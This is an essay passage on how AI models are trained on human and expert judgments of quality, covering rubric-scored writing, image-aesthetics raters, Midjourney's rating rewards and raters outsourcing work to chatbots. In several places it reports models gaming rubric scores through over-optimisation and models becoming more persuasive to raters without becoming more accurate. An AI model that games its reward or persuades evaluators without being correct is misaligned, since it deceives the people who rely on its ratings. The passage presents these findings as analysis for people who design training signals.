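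The rubrics listed the claims and results a section should contain, so a replacement that crammed in the whole paper scored well, while the human author lost points for leaving things out on purpose.

Li and colleagues fixed this by treating the human original as the right answer, so the experts contributed only by having written good papers. A language model looked at cases where the AI section had scored higher and rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics, repeating this until human sections scored higher. On papers not used in this process, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the AI's favour to about 2.8 points in the human's. The revised rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection.

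The method counts a judge as correct whenever it prefers the human paper, so a rubric could succeed by recognising human writing instead of good writing. Li and colleagues checked for this by sorting the human papers by quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6's versions by an average of 1.39 points, middling ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. So the rubrics track something like quality. But even the poor papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's versions on average, which may mean the rubrics also give some credit for sounding human.

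They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, to score well on the rubrics. After each round they made a new rubric aimed at the trained model's remaining faults. They scaled the results so that human writing always scores 10:

| Writer | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, trained on rubric 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, trained on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
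| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen first with 9.6, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The two are tied on rubric 3, the only one Qwen hadn't trained on, which is still impressive for a small model.

The second row shows the risk of over-optimisation. One round of training raised Qwen's score on rubric 1 by almost three points, lowered it on rubric 2 by more than three, and left it unchanged on rubric 3. Some of the fall was to be expected, since rubric 2 was designed to catch that version's faults. But a developer who looked only at rubric 1 would have thought that Qwen now wrote better than the human authors. Rubric 2 was supposed to prevent models from outscoring the human authors, but eight of the ten models tested still did.

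The same danger appeared in another form with stories. Training raised Qwen's score on a story rubric from 2.8 to 8.2, above every other model tested, but it also lengthened Qwen's average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Adding a reward for matching the human authors' sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features brought the average down to 20. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so it didn't reflect this change in style. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a judge too weak to recognise good articles.

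The evidence from human readers consists of 38 judgments, all by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections for their own papers and in 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. Chance is very unlikely to produce such lopsided results, and an author is an expert on what her own introduction should say.

The researchers weren't told which version of Qwen had written each section, but they knew which faults they had trained it to avoid. They mention that the untrained model tended to write a miniature of the whole paper, so they could often have guessed which version was which. They also compared the trained model only with the untrained version, and no human reader compared it with the original authors or with Claude. Their judgments therefore support the claim that training improved a small model, but not that anyone has solved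 slop. Having outside readers compare the trained model's sections with the originals would be a much better test.

### Two thousand photographs and one team's taste

Image developers have relied even more on a few people's taste. In 2023, Meta trained an image generator called Emu on 1.1 billion pictures with captions, then fine-tuned it on only 2,000. Software cut a huge collection down to about 200,000 candidates. General annotators reduced these to 20,000, and people who understood composition, lighting and other principles of photography chose the final 2,000. When raters compared pictures from the model before and after fine-tuning, they found the later version's picture more attractive 82.9% of the time.

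So few pictures can teach a model which of the many bicycles it can already draw should be its default, but not what a bicycle looks like. Meta stopped this training early to keep the generator from overfitting to the small set. Emu did well with raters who were asked about visual appeal. That shows experts can choose examples that other people like, but it doesn't show whether they can rescue good pictures that most people would vote down.

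The company Krea took on that second problem with FLUX.1 Krea, released in July 2025. Krea complained that a popular program for scoring attractiveness favoured pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright light. The company fine-tuned an early version of Flux on pictures that matched its team's taste, then collected preferences from people who understood that taste. It used fewer than a million pictures and said quality mattered more than quantity. In Guo and colleagues' test, FLUX.1 Krea followed unusual captions better than the other Flux models.

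Krea deliberately chose one taste, without claiming it was the correct one, and accepted that some people wouldn't like it. The evidence is Krea's own account, with no controlled comparison to separate the effect of its taste from that of its starting model. But its approach suggests an alternative to averaging votes. A developer could offer one model that makes grainy photographs and another that makes smooth ones, and let people choose between them.

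### Combining users' and experts' scores

Most developers won't want to ignore either group, so they need a rule for disagreements. Suppose users give reply A a score of 0.9 and reply B a score of 0.4, while experts give them 0.3 and 0.8. If w is the experts' share of the weight, the totals are

A = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w

B = 0.4(1 − w) + 0.8w.

At w = 0.5 the replies tie with 0.6 each. Below that A wins, and above it B wins.

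Now suppose the program predicting users' reactions uses a scale three times as wide, so that users' scores become 2.7 for A and 1.2 for B. The users haven't changed their minds, but with equal weights A now wins by 1.5 to 1.0. The experts' scores would need three quarters of the weight to produce a tie. A company's statement that experts have "half the weight" therefore means little unless the two sets of scores are equally spread out.

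Developers can correct for this by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation, but the spread sometimes carries information. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reply that wins 55% of votes is only 0.2 points ahead, while one that wins 73% is 1 point ahead. If users are split 55 to 45 in favour of A and experts are split 73 to 27 in favour of B, B wins easily when the raw scores are added. That may be right if the users hardly care, but it would be wrong if nearly half of them hated A and the rest loved it. Stretching the users' scores to match the experts' would give users more influence, but it would also magnify the effect of any careless clicks.

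Adding scores has another weakness, which grows as training continues. If the chatbot learns a trick that drives the predicted user score up to 5, even the worst expert score can't offset it when the two are weighted equally. A minimum expert score prevents this. A minimum of 0.5 rules out A, however much users love it, and the remaining replies can then be ranked by users' scores. However, experts may reject harmless things people enjoy. And as the research on two curators showed, requiring both groups' approval can leave less variety than either group would alone.

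Sometimes experts and users can judge different aspects of a response. A pharmacist can judge whether a chatbot gave the right dose, and the patient can judge whether she understood the answer. A developer could also give experts most of the weight on medical questions and users most of it on birthday poems. Developers can't calculate the correct weights, but they can compare several settings on an outcome neither score measures directly, such as whether people still think the advice was good a month later.

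### What goes wrong with experts

Cost limits the use of expert judges. In their study of literary imitations, Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $75 for ten comparisons of quality, or $7.50 each. They paid general readers about $15 an hour, which is $1 per comparison if reading two excerpts takes four minutes. Labelling 100,000 pairs, the number Gao and colleagues used, would cost $750,000 with the writers and $100,000 with the general readers, while users' likes are free.

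A company with billions in revenue can easily afford $750,000. Getting the experts' time is harder, especially if their judgments go out of date as quickly as those of Meta's trained annotators did. Automated grading partly helps. RAND found that its best rubric-based automated grader did about as well as a small pilot group of human graders, for several orders of magnitude less time and money. But those people weren't experts, so the result doesn't show that the automated grader can replace experts.

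Having few labels may hurt less than it seems. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula for the value of extra data, a thousand comparisons give about 71% of the gain from a million. A thousand comparisons from experts could therefore easily be worth more than a million from people who can't see the errors. This is only a rough guide, since the formula comes from experiments without human judges.

With a small panel, however, the model can pick up the members' quirks. If three writers all dislike adverbs, the model will learn to avoid them. Even the writers in the imitation study agreed only moderately about the prompted excerpts. A majority verdict hides such disagreements, which the developer may need, because if two experts consistently disagree, the developer could train a separate model on each one's judgments.

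Experts' scores can also be gamed, as Qwen's long sentences suggest. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, warned in September 2026 that training on rubrics can also lead to over-optimisation. Its suggested fix, rubric dropout, is based on a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. Experts shape the criteria, but the chatbot is then trained to maximise the scores a program assigns using them, so someone still has to check the output.

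Experts also miss things. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite reporting in *The New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. The imitations may have been good, so this isn't necessarily bad judgment. A 2026 contest for AI-written fiction is a more telling case, because the judges knew that AI had written the stories. In networked's Hacker News thread, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, Gwern argues that many of the stories were veiled allegories about powerless AIs that deserve more autonomy. He says that most of the judges hadn't noticed this while reading the semifinalists.

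Readers can find allegories almost anywhere, so his interpretation may be too generous to the stories. If he is right, though, the judges missed a form of sameness, much as users do when they see one reply at a time. Judges also need enough time. The experienced readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes per question and accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, so a developer who rushes expert judges is paying extra for much the same mistakes.

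### Is it elitist to overrule users?

If most people prefer the simpler poem, it isn't obvious why 28 graduates of writing programmes should decide what a chatbot writes. This objection is good when the disagreement is about taste. Someone who enjoys a poem because she understood it hasn't made a mistake, and a developer who withholds it for her own good is being condescending. The large majority of chatbot users will never want prose like Annie Ernaux's.

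The objection is much weaker when the expert knows something that the user would want to know. A patient may like a reply recommending a dangerous dose because they don't know it is dangerous, not because their taste differs from a doctor's. Few people would want likes to determine how chatbots should respond to people in distress. Scale Labs had licensed clinicians write the criteria for its test of those responses, which covers 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm.

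Users also know things that experts don't. An expert reading a conversation later has to guess whether the reply answered the question the user had in mind, suited her in tone, or was too long to read on her phone. Users also cover languages, jobs and hobbies for which a company has no expert, and they notice when something breaks overnight. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold, which a panel that valued brevity might never have done. These are good reasons to keep collecting users' signals even if experts have the final say on accuracy.

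Many cases fall between taste and error. Readers who like a story might change their minds when someone points out that it contains nine clichés, or they might still like it. A developer could find out which by having readers choose between two stories, showing them an expert's marks on both, and asking them to choose again. Some readers might switch only because they defer to the expert, so the developer would show another group the same kind of marks on randomly chosen sentences. If the expert's marks changed many more minds than the random ones, the expert would have told readers something they cared about, and her judgment would deserve more weight. Otherwise, she and the readers would just have different tastes.

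## When the judges belong to the platform

An image service that wants expert judges will find plenty among its own customers. Some have made thousands of pictures with it, other users admire their work, and many would judge in exchange for free credits. Suppose the company invites the best 50. They are skilled enough to judge, but they are also embedded raters, meaning they use, create for or earn from the platform whose output they judge.

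The panel may be worth far fewer than 50 opinions if its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, ten judges are worth 6.9 and a thousand are worth 19.6, and no number of judges is ever worth more than 20. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could produce such correlations among paid annotators, but it doesn't measure them. People on the same platform may share tastes and interests as well.

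### Whose taste LAION's predictor learned

The best-documented example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small program that estimates how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. It comes from LAION, a non-profit that the German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021 to create open datasets. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the scores that Schuhmann had used to train the program, partly through an unlisted YouTube video they found on LAION's Discord server.

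| Training set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Photographers on a contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

Most of these people were judging work from their own community. The photographers took part in the website's contests. The 294 enthusiasts generated pictures with a Discord bot and rated the results. The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings.

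Schuhmann included each set once, and the predictor learned a single average score for each image. A picture with one vote therefore counted as much as one with 200. The two smaller sets contain 40% of the images but about 0.4% of the ratings, so an AI enthusiast's vote carried about 170 times as much weight as a photographer's.

The photographers' scores also aren't comparable across contests, because voters on the contest site judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A predictor trained on these scores could learn to give low scores to gloomy pictures even if voters thought they were excellent.

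Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Only 177 of the museum's images scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of them. No African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman work reached the threshold.

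The researchers see an "imperial gaze" in these results, but the type of object may explain much of the pattern. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art passed either. WikiArt gives a fairer comparison because it consists mostly of flat pictures by Western artists:

| Group in WikiArt | Images | Scored at least 6.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès (French city scenes) | 214 | 208 | 97% |
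| Realism | 10,733 | 634 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |

A developer who used this threshold would keep nearly everything by Cortès and throw away all but one Picasso. This is strong evidence that the predictor scores realistic pictures higher, but it doesn't show why. Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor on other people's scores. About 60% of its training images were photographs, which could explain the result even if the raters had no particular preference for realism. The paper also describes the predictor as designed to Schuhmann's taste. Schuhmann said he chose the mix of datasets by his own taste, but hundreds of other people supplied the scores.

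LAION used this predictor to select about 1.2 billion images from the web, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection. Researchers used the most strictly filtered subset, about 625,000 images, to fine-tune other generators. Some also used the predictor to grade generated images. A generator trained on images that the predictor scores highly will probably do well when graded by the same predictor, regardless of what people think of its output.

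Schuhmann had asked for volunteers to improve the predictor, but by January 2026 LAION hadn't released a replacement. Developers now publish so little about their training data that outsiders can't tell how many current generators depend on the predictor.

### The customers who left

A service that collects votes from its subscribers loses the votes of people who cancel because they dislike the pictures. Suppose it starts with 500 customers who vote for the glossier picture 80% of the time and 500 who do so 30% of the time. Glossy pictures win 55% of the votes. Each month, 2% of the first group and 10% of the second cancel. After a year, 392 of the first group and 141 of the second remain, and glossy pictures win 67% of the votes. The company might think its customers' tastes had changed, when the increase came entirely from cancellations.

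The panel of 50 would make this worse, because someone who has made thousands of pictures with a service has probably liked, or at least tolerated, its style for a long time.

Image services don't publish how their former customers would have voted. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) provides indirect evidence that those missing votes could matter. It analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people saw 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and named a favourite. Among those most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI picture, compared with 60% among the most positive. So people who dislike AI art choose somewhat differently even without labels. But the test compared AI art with human art, while a service needs to know how its former customers would choose between two of its own pictures.

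### Growing used to the style

The customers who stay may come to like the style more. The online essay *How reality turns to slop* proposes a feedback loop in which AI images make people expect more exaggerated pictures, and human ratings then pass that expectation on to the next model. The essay's author calls the argument somewhat speculative.

Exposure can change people's taste in art. In *Taste in Art*, Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017) found that people rated some abstract pictures more highly after a lecture that showed them images of stained tissue. A lecture on art history raised ratings of all the pictures, while a lecture on a town's history, with no images, had no such effect. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, participants gave works they had seen in an earlier session an average liking score of 3.4, compared with 3.2 for new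 ones.

Repetition can also put people off. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes two seemingly conflicting lines of research. Ratings tend to fall when people judge the same things repeatedly in one sitting, but liking tends to rise when people see something repeatedly before judging it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them.

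People who use an image service every day and rate its pictures in long sessions could be affected in both ways. Gwern's standards slipped as he rated, but he also felt the experience had made him "even more allergic to 'AI slop'".

None of these experiments followed users of an AI image service, so it is still a conjecture that such services change their users' taste in ways that reinforce the house style. If they do, the effect may be strongest in the panel's heavy users, who have had the most exposure. Art expertise might protect them, since the experts in the study of familiar artworks showed no clear effect when the researchers analysed them separately. But the differences between experts and other participants weren't statistically significant, and expertise in art isn't the same as experience with an image generator.

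A company could test the conjecture by having new customers judge 100 pairs of pictures when they join and again three months later. A similar group without access to the service would judge the same pairs on the same dates. If only the customers' choices changed, using the service would be the likely reason. The company would have to retest customers who had cancelled, or it would confuse a change in taste with a change in which customers remained.

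### How Midjourney rewards its raters

Midjourney's subscribers can influence its pictures by picking images for their own style profile, voting on what appears on the public Explore page, and comparing pairs of images before a new version comes out, according to the help page *Complete Tasks*. The top 2,000 raters each day earn one hour of fast computing time, which they can use only with an active subscription.

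Why Try AI's *Midjourney Pricing* gives one user's estimate that about 100 ratings are enough to win an extra hour, which it says would otherwise cost $4. By that estimate, someone could earn the hour in 25 minutes by spending 15 seconds on each pair, or in just over three minutes by spending two seconds on each.

Midjourney suspended this reward in *Halting free-gpu rewards* because of automation and abuse by a large group, "perhaps as much as 50%". It didn't specify whether the figure referred to raters or ratings. Midjourney later restored the reward in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, added a system for detecting bots, and warned that people who pressed buttons at random might lose their accounts. The same announcement recommended keyboard shortcuts for faster rating.

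Random votes do less damage than hasty ones. Suppose careful raters prefer a subtle picture to a striking one 70% of the time. If half of all votes are random, the subtle picture still wins with 60% of the vote. If that half instead comes from raters who glance at the pair and choose the striking picture 80% of the time, the subtle picture gets only 45%.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) predicts that unmonitored annotators will save effort by giving random answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistent answers in two datasets of human ratings leaned in particular directions, which is more worrying because it means careless answers don't necessarily cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings of text, so they don't show how hasty people judge pictures.

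One user, Gwern, wrote about a week he spent rating images in 2024. He saw the same images repeatedly and passed dozens of attention checks, which he began to find insulting. He also ignored the prompts because so many attractive pictures failed to follow them. His votes could therefore have rewarded pictures that weren't what the original user had asked for.

That is partly a result of the question, since Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* asks raters only which picture they find more beautiful.

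The votes affect people who never rate anything. According to Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, the model fills in whatever a prompt leaves open with "the combined biases and preferences of our community". The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models v7 before summer video by end of year* reports that founder David Holz gave the same explanation for the recognisable "Midjourney look".

Personalisation lets customers replace some of those defaults with their own taste. At first, this took about 200 ratings or likes. Gwern thought it was worth doing, and a user who replied to him said it had somehow captured some of the user's own key tastes, even though most of the images the user had ranked were "crap". But newcomers still get the community's taste. If Midjourney recruited expert judges from its daily winners, it would be choosing them partly for how much they rate, which favours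 fast raters.

### Voting with something at stake

Subscribers who vote on the Explore page may also have pictures competing for a place there. Someone who sells fantasy portraits benefits if the page makes them popular, and again if the next model gets better at making them. She can favor them without cheating, because she may sincerely think they are the best pictures on the site, which could be why she makes them.

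A minority like this can change the result. If 20% of voters always choose their own style and the other 80% split 60 to 40 in favour of a different one, the minority's style wins with 52% of the vote. This can happen without the organised sabotage that Wei and Zhang modelled.

The 50 creators on our imaginary panel probably have more at stake than most users. Their reputations may depend on tricks that work with the current model, so they could lose followers or income if a better model made those tricks unnecessary. Paying them to judge wouldn't remove that interest, and neither would their skill, because people who know a style well can also recognise their own work and their friends' work.

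### When raters ask a chatbot

A person paid to judge can hand the work to an AI model. An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33–46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise scientific abstracts used a language model. The estimate was based on keystrokes and an automatic classifier. Summarising is an obvious job for a chatbot, so we can't infer from this figure how many people would use one to choose between two pictures.

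Newer estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They found signs of AI use in the written answers of under 10% of participants on Prolific, a research platform, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found none among 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI. They could not confirm individual cases, and each group had only about 50 people.

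Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had much better data in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 of their submissions. Only 1% of the submissions showed AI help, although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once. The rate didn't rise over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

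This suggests that alarm about Prolific is overdone, but the researchers saw only the workers' ChatGPT use. About three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the sample left out people who seldom use ChatGPT.

About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the kind of response developers collect as preference data. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

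None of these studies measured AI use by people whose ratings train a model. The possible effect depends heavily on how common such use is. Suppose people are evenly split between a plain reply and a polished one, and a chatbot always recommends the polished one. If 1% of raters follow the chatbot, the polished reply gets 50.5% of the votes. If 40% do, it gets 70%, and the raters appear to agree even though many are repeating the chatbot's recommendation. AI judges' preference for AI writing would add to the problem.

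Recruiting a chatbot's heaviest users wouldn't help. Sehgal and colleagues found that a worker's odds of using ChatGPT in a study roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. They found no such link with the number of studies a worker had completed, so a long record of studies isn't necessarily a reason to suspect a rater.

### Asking the audience to spot slop

Some platforms have begun to ask their users what they dislike. According to The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions*, YouTube started showing some viewers that question on 17 March 2026, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "extremely". LinkedIn said in July that dealing with slop was a top priority and developed a button for reporting it, according to The Indian Express.

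Users on X immediately accused YouTube of collecting free labels to train a video generator whose output nobody would recognise as slop. The Daily Dot presents this as a theory and offers no evidence for it. YouTube's chief executive had written in January that the company was building on its systems for fighting spam and clickbait to reduce low-quality AI content, which suggests that the answers may have the simpler use of helping to identify such content. There is no public evidence that YouTube or LinkedIn trains a generator on such answers.

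The same answers would have different effects in the two systems. A filter could use them to find videos that viewers consider slop and show those videos less often. A generator trained to get fewer answers calling its videos slop would learn to make videos that don't *feel* like slop. It might give them more substance, or it might drop the cheerful synthetic voice that viewers had learned to recognize.

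These answers come from the same audience whose clicks and watch time helped determine which videos spread. People who gave up on YouTube because of slop won't see the question, and those who remain may have a different idea of what is normal. The Indian Express reported an experiment by the video-editing company Kapwing in which more than 20% of the first short videos YouTube showed new users were AI slop.

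Still, the question provides information that a like can't. Someone can enjoy a video of a cat driving a bus and also call it slop. If YouTube compared likes with the answers to this question, it could find videos that people like but call slop, and ask independent judges to review those first.

Companies can also look for slop without asking viewers about individual videos. Google researchers searched for suspicious upload rates and for templates repeated across accounts. They found 50,000 clusters of accounts, which were then taken down. This method can detect sameness that no viewer would notice from one video. Some experts worried that it would also penalise people who legitimately publish a lot.

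### Finding more independent judges

The company with the panel of 50 could show the same pictures to a second panel of people who had never used the service and people who had cancelled. In the earlier example, those who left would choose the glossy picture 42% of the time, compared with 67% for those who stayed. Weighting the two groups by size would recover the original 55%. Real former customers would be harder to use, because many won't answer and some left because of the price or because they had finished a project.

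Balancing the existing raters by age or country can keep one large group of users from outweighing the others, but it can't recover the opinions of people who have left. Midjourney's *V7 Rating Party* asks raters to fill in a demographic survey to help balance the default style across "all the types of people in our community". If most older customers who disliked the style have left, giving more weight to the older customers who remain won't make up for the missing opinions.

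Blind judging, in which judges aren't told who or what made a picture, helps against favouritism but can't hide a recognisable style. Chen and Zhu found that people form their own beliefs about who made a picture. In every group, from the most hostile to AI art to the most favourable, between a third and two fifths of people had an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made. A developer using outside judges should therefore ask them afterwards who they think made each picture, and check whether their votes follow their guesses.

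The company could also replace some judges every few months and have veterans and newcomers judge the same fixed set of pairs. If the veterans increasingly preferred the house style and the newcomers didn't, the company would notice the drift before it affected the whole panel. Paying judges for a fixed amount of time, instead of rewarding those who rate the most, would remove the incentive to rush.

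Disclosing interests takes little effort and lets a developer compare the votes of people who have something to gain with those of people who don't, but it may achieve little on its own. The documentation for the pictures that the 294 AI enthusiasts rated included a warning that participants were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably lived mainly in the United States and Europe, and didn't have universal preferences. Their scores still helped train a filter for more than a billion images.

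A different approach is to keep the embedded raters but give more credit to agreement between people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. In simplified form, its algorithm treats each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

X's model for scoring notes includes a term that accounts for people approving of a note because it suits their side. X shows a note publicly only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

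Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% are on the right. Everyone on the left and 20% of those on the right approve one note, while 70% of each side approve another. By total approval, the first note wins, 84% to 70%. The algorithm would attribute much of the first note's support to its slant and score it at roughly 60%, the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates. The second note would stay at 70% and win.

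*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes as well and training them on human raters' verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. This should give a model less reward for flattering one side. But a model might still learn to write false notes that persuade both sides, since Wen and colleagues saw models become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

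Agreement across groups is a poor test of style and works better for corrections and factual answers. The algorithm infers which viewpoints exist from the people who vote. If everyone who dislikes glossy pictures has left, it may divide the remaining users by their views on anime and photography, and count a glossy picture that both groups like as having broad support. It would also discard pictures that one group loves and another hates. In the photographers' contests that LAION drew on, the most divisive pictures tended to be unconventional.

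### What insiders know

There is a good case for embedded raters because they know what people ask an image generator for and which requests it handles badly. They can tell a difficult picture from an easy one that looks impressive. An outside photographer might admire the light in a picture without knowing that the model gives every picture that light, whereas a regular user would recognise it at once. Before version 8, Midjourney showed raters plain and even bad pictures made from real users' prompts to learn what its community wanted, which a panel of outsiders would know much less about.

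Outsiders have biases too. Some dislike AI art so much that they would mark down any picture they suspected was machine-made, and a professional illustrator may have a financial reason to want the generator to fail. Having a stake can also make insiders more careful, because someone who earns a living with a tool loses clients if its pictures all begin to look the same.

Midjourney also has a legitimate reason to follow its customers' taste, because they pay for the pictures. Someone who has never wanted a fantasy portrait probably shouldn't decide how one should look. The main problem with LAION's predictor was that other developers used scores from photographers and AI enthusiasts, who had particular tastes, as a general measure of quality.

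A company could test whether insiders or outsiders are better judges for a particular purpose. It could have both groups choose from the same pairs of illustrations, then see whose choices better predicted what art directors bought, or which pictures customers still liked after six months. If the insiders did better, replacing them with outsiders for the sake of independence would make the training signal worse.
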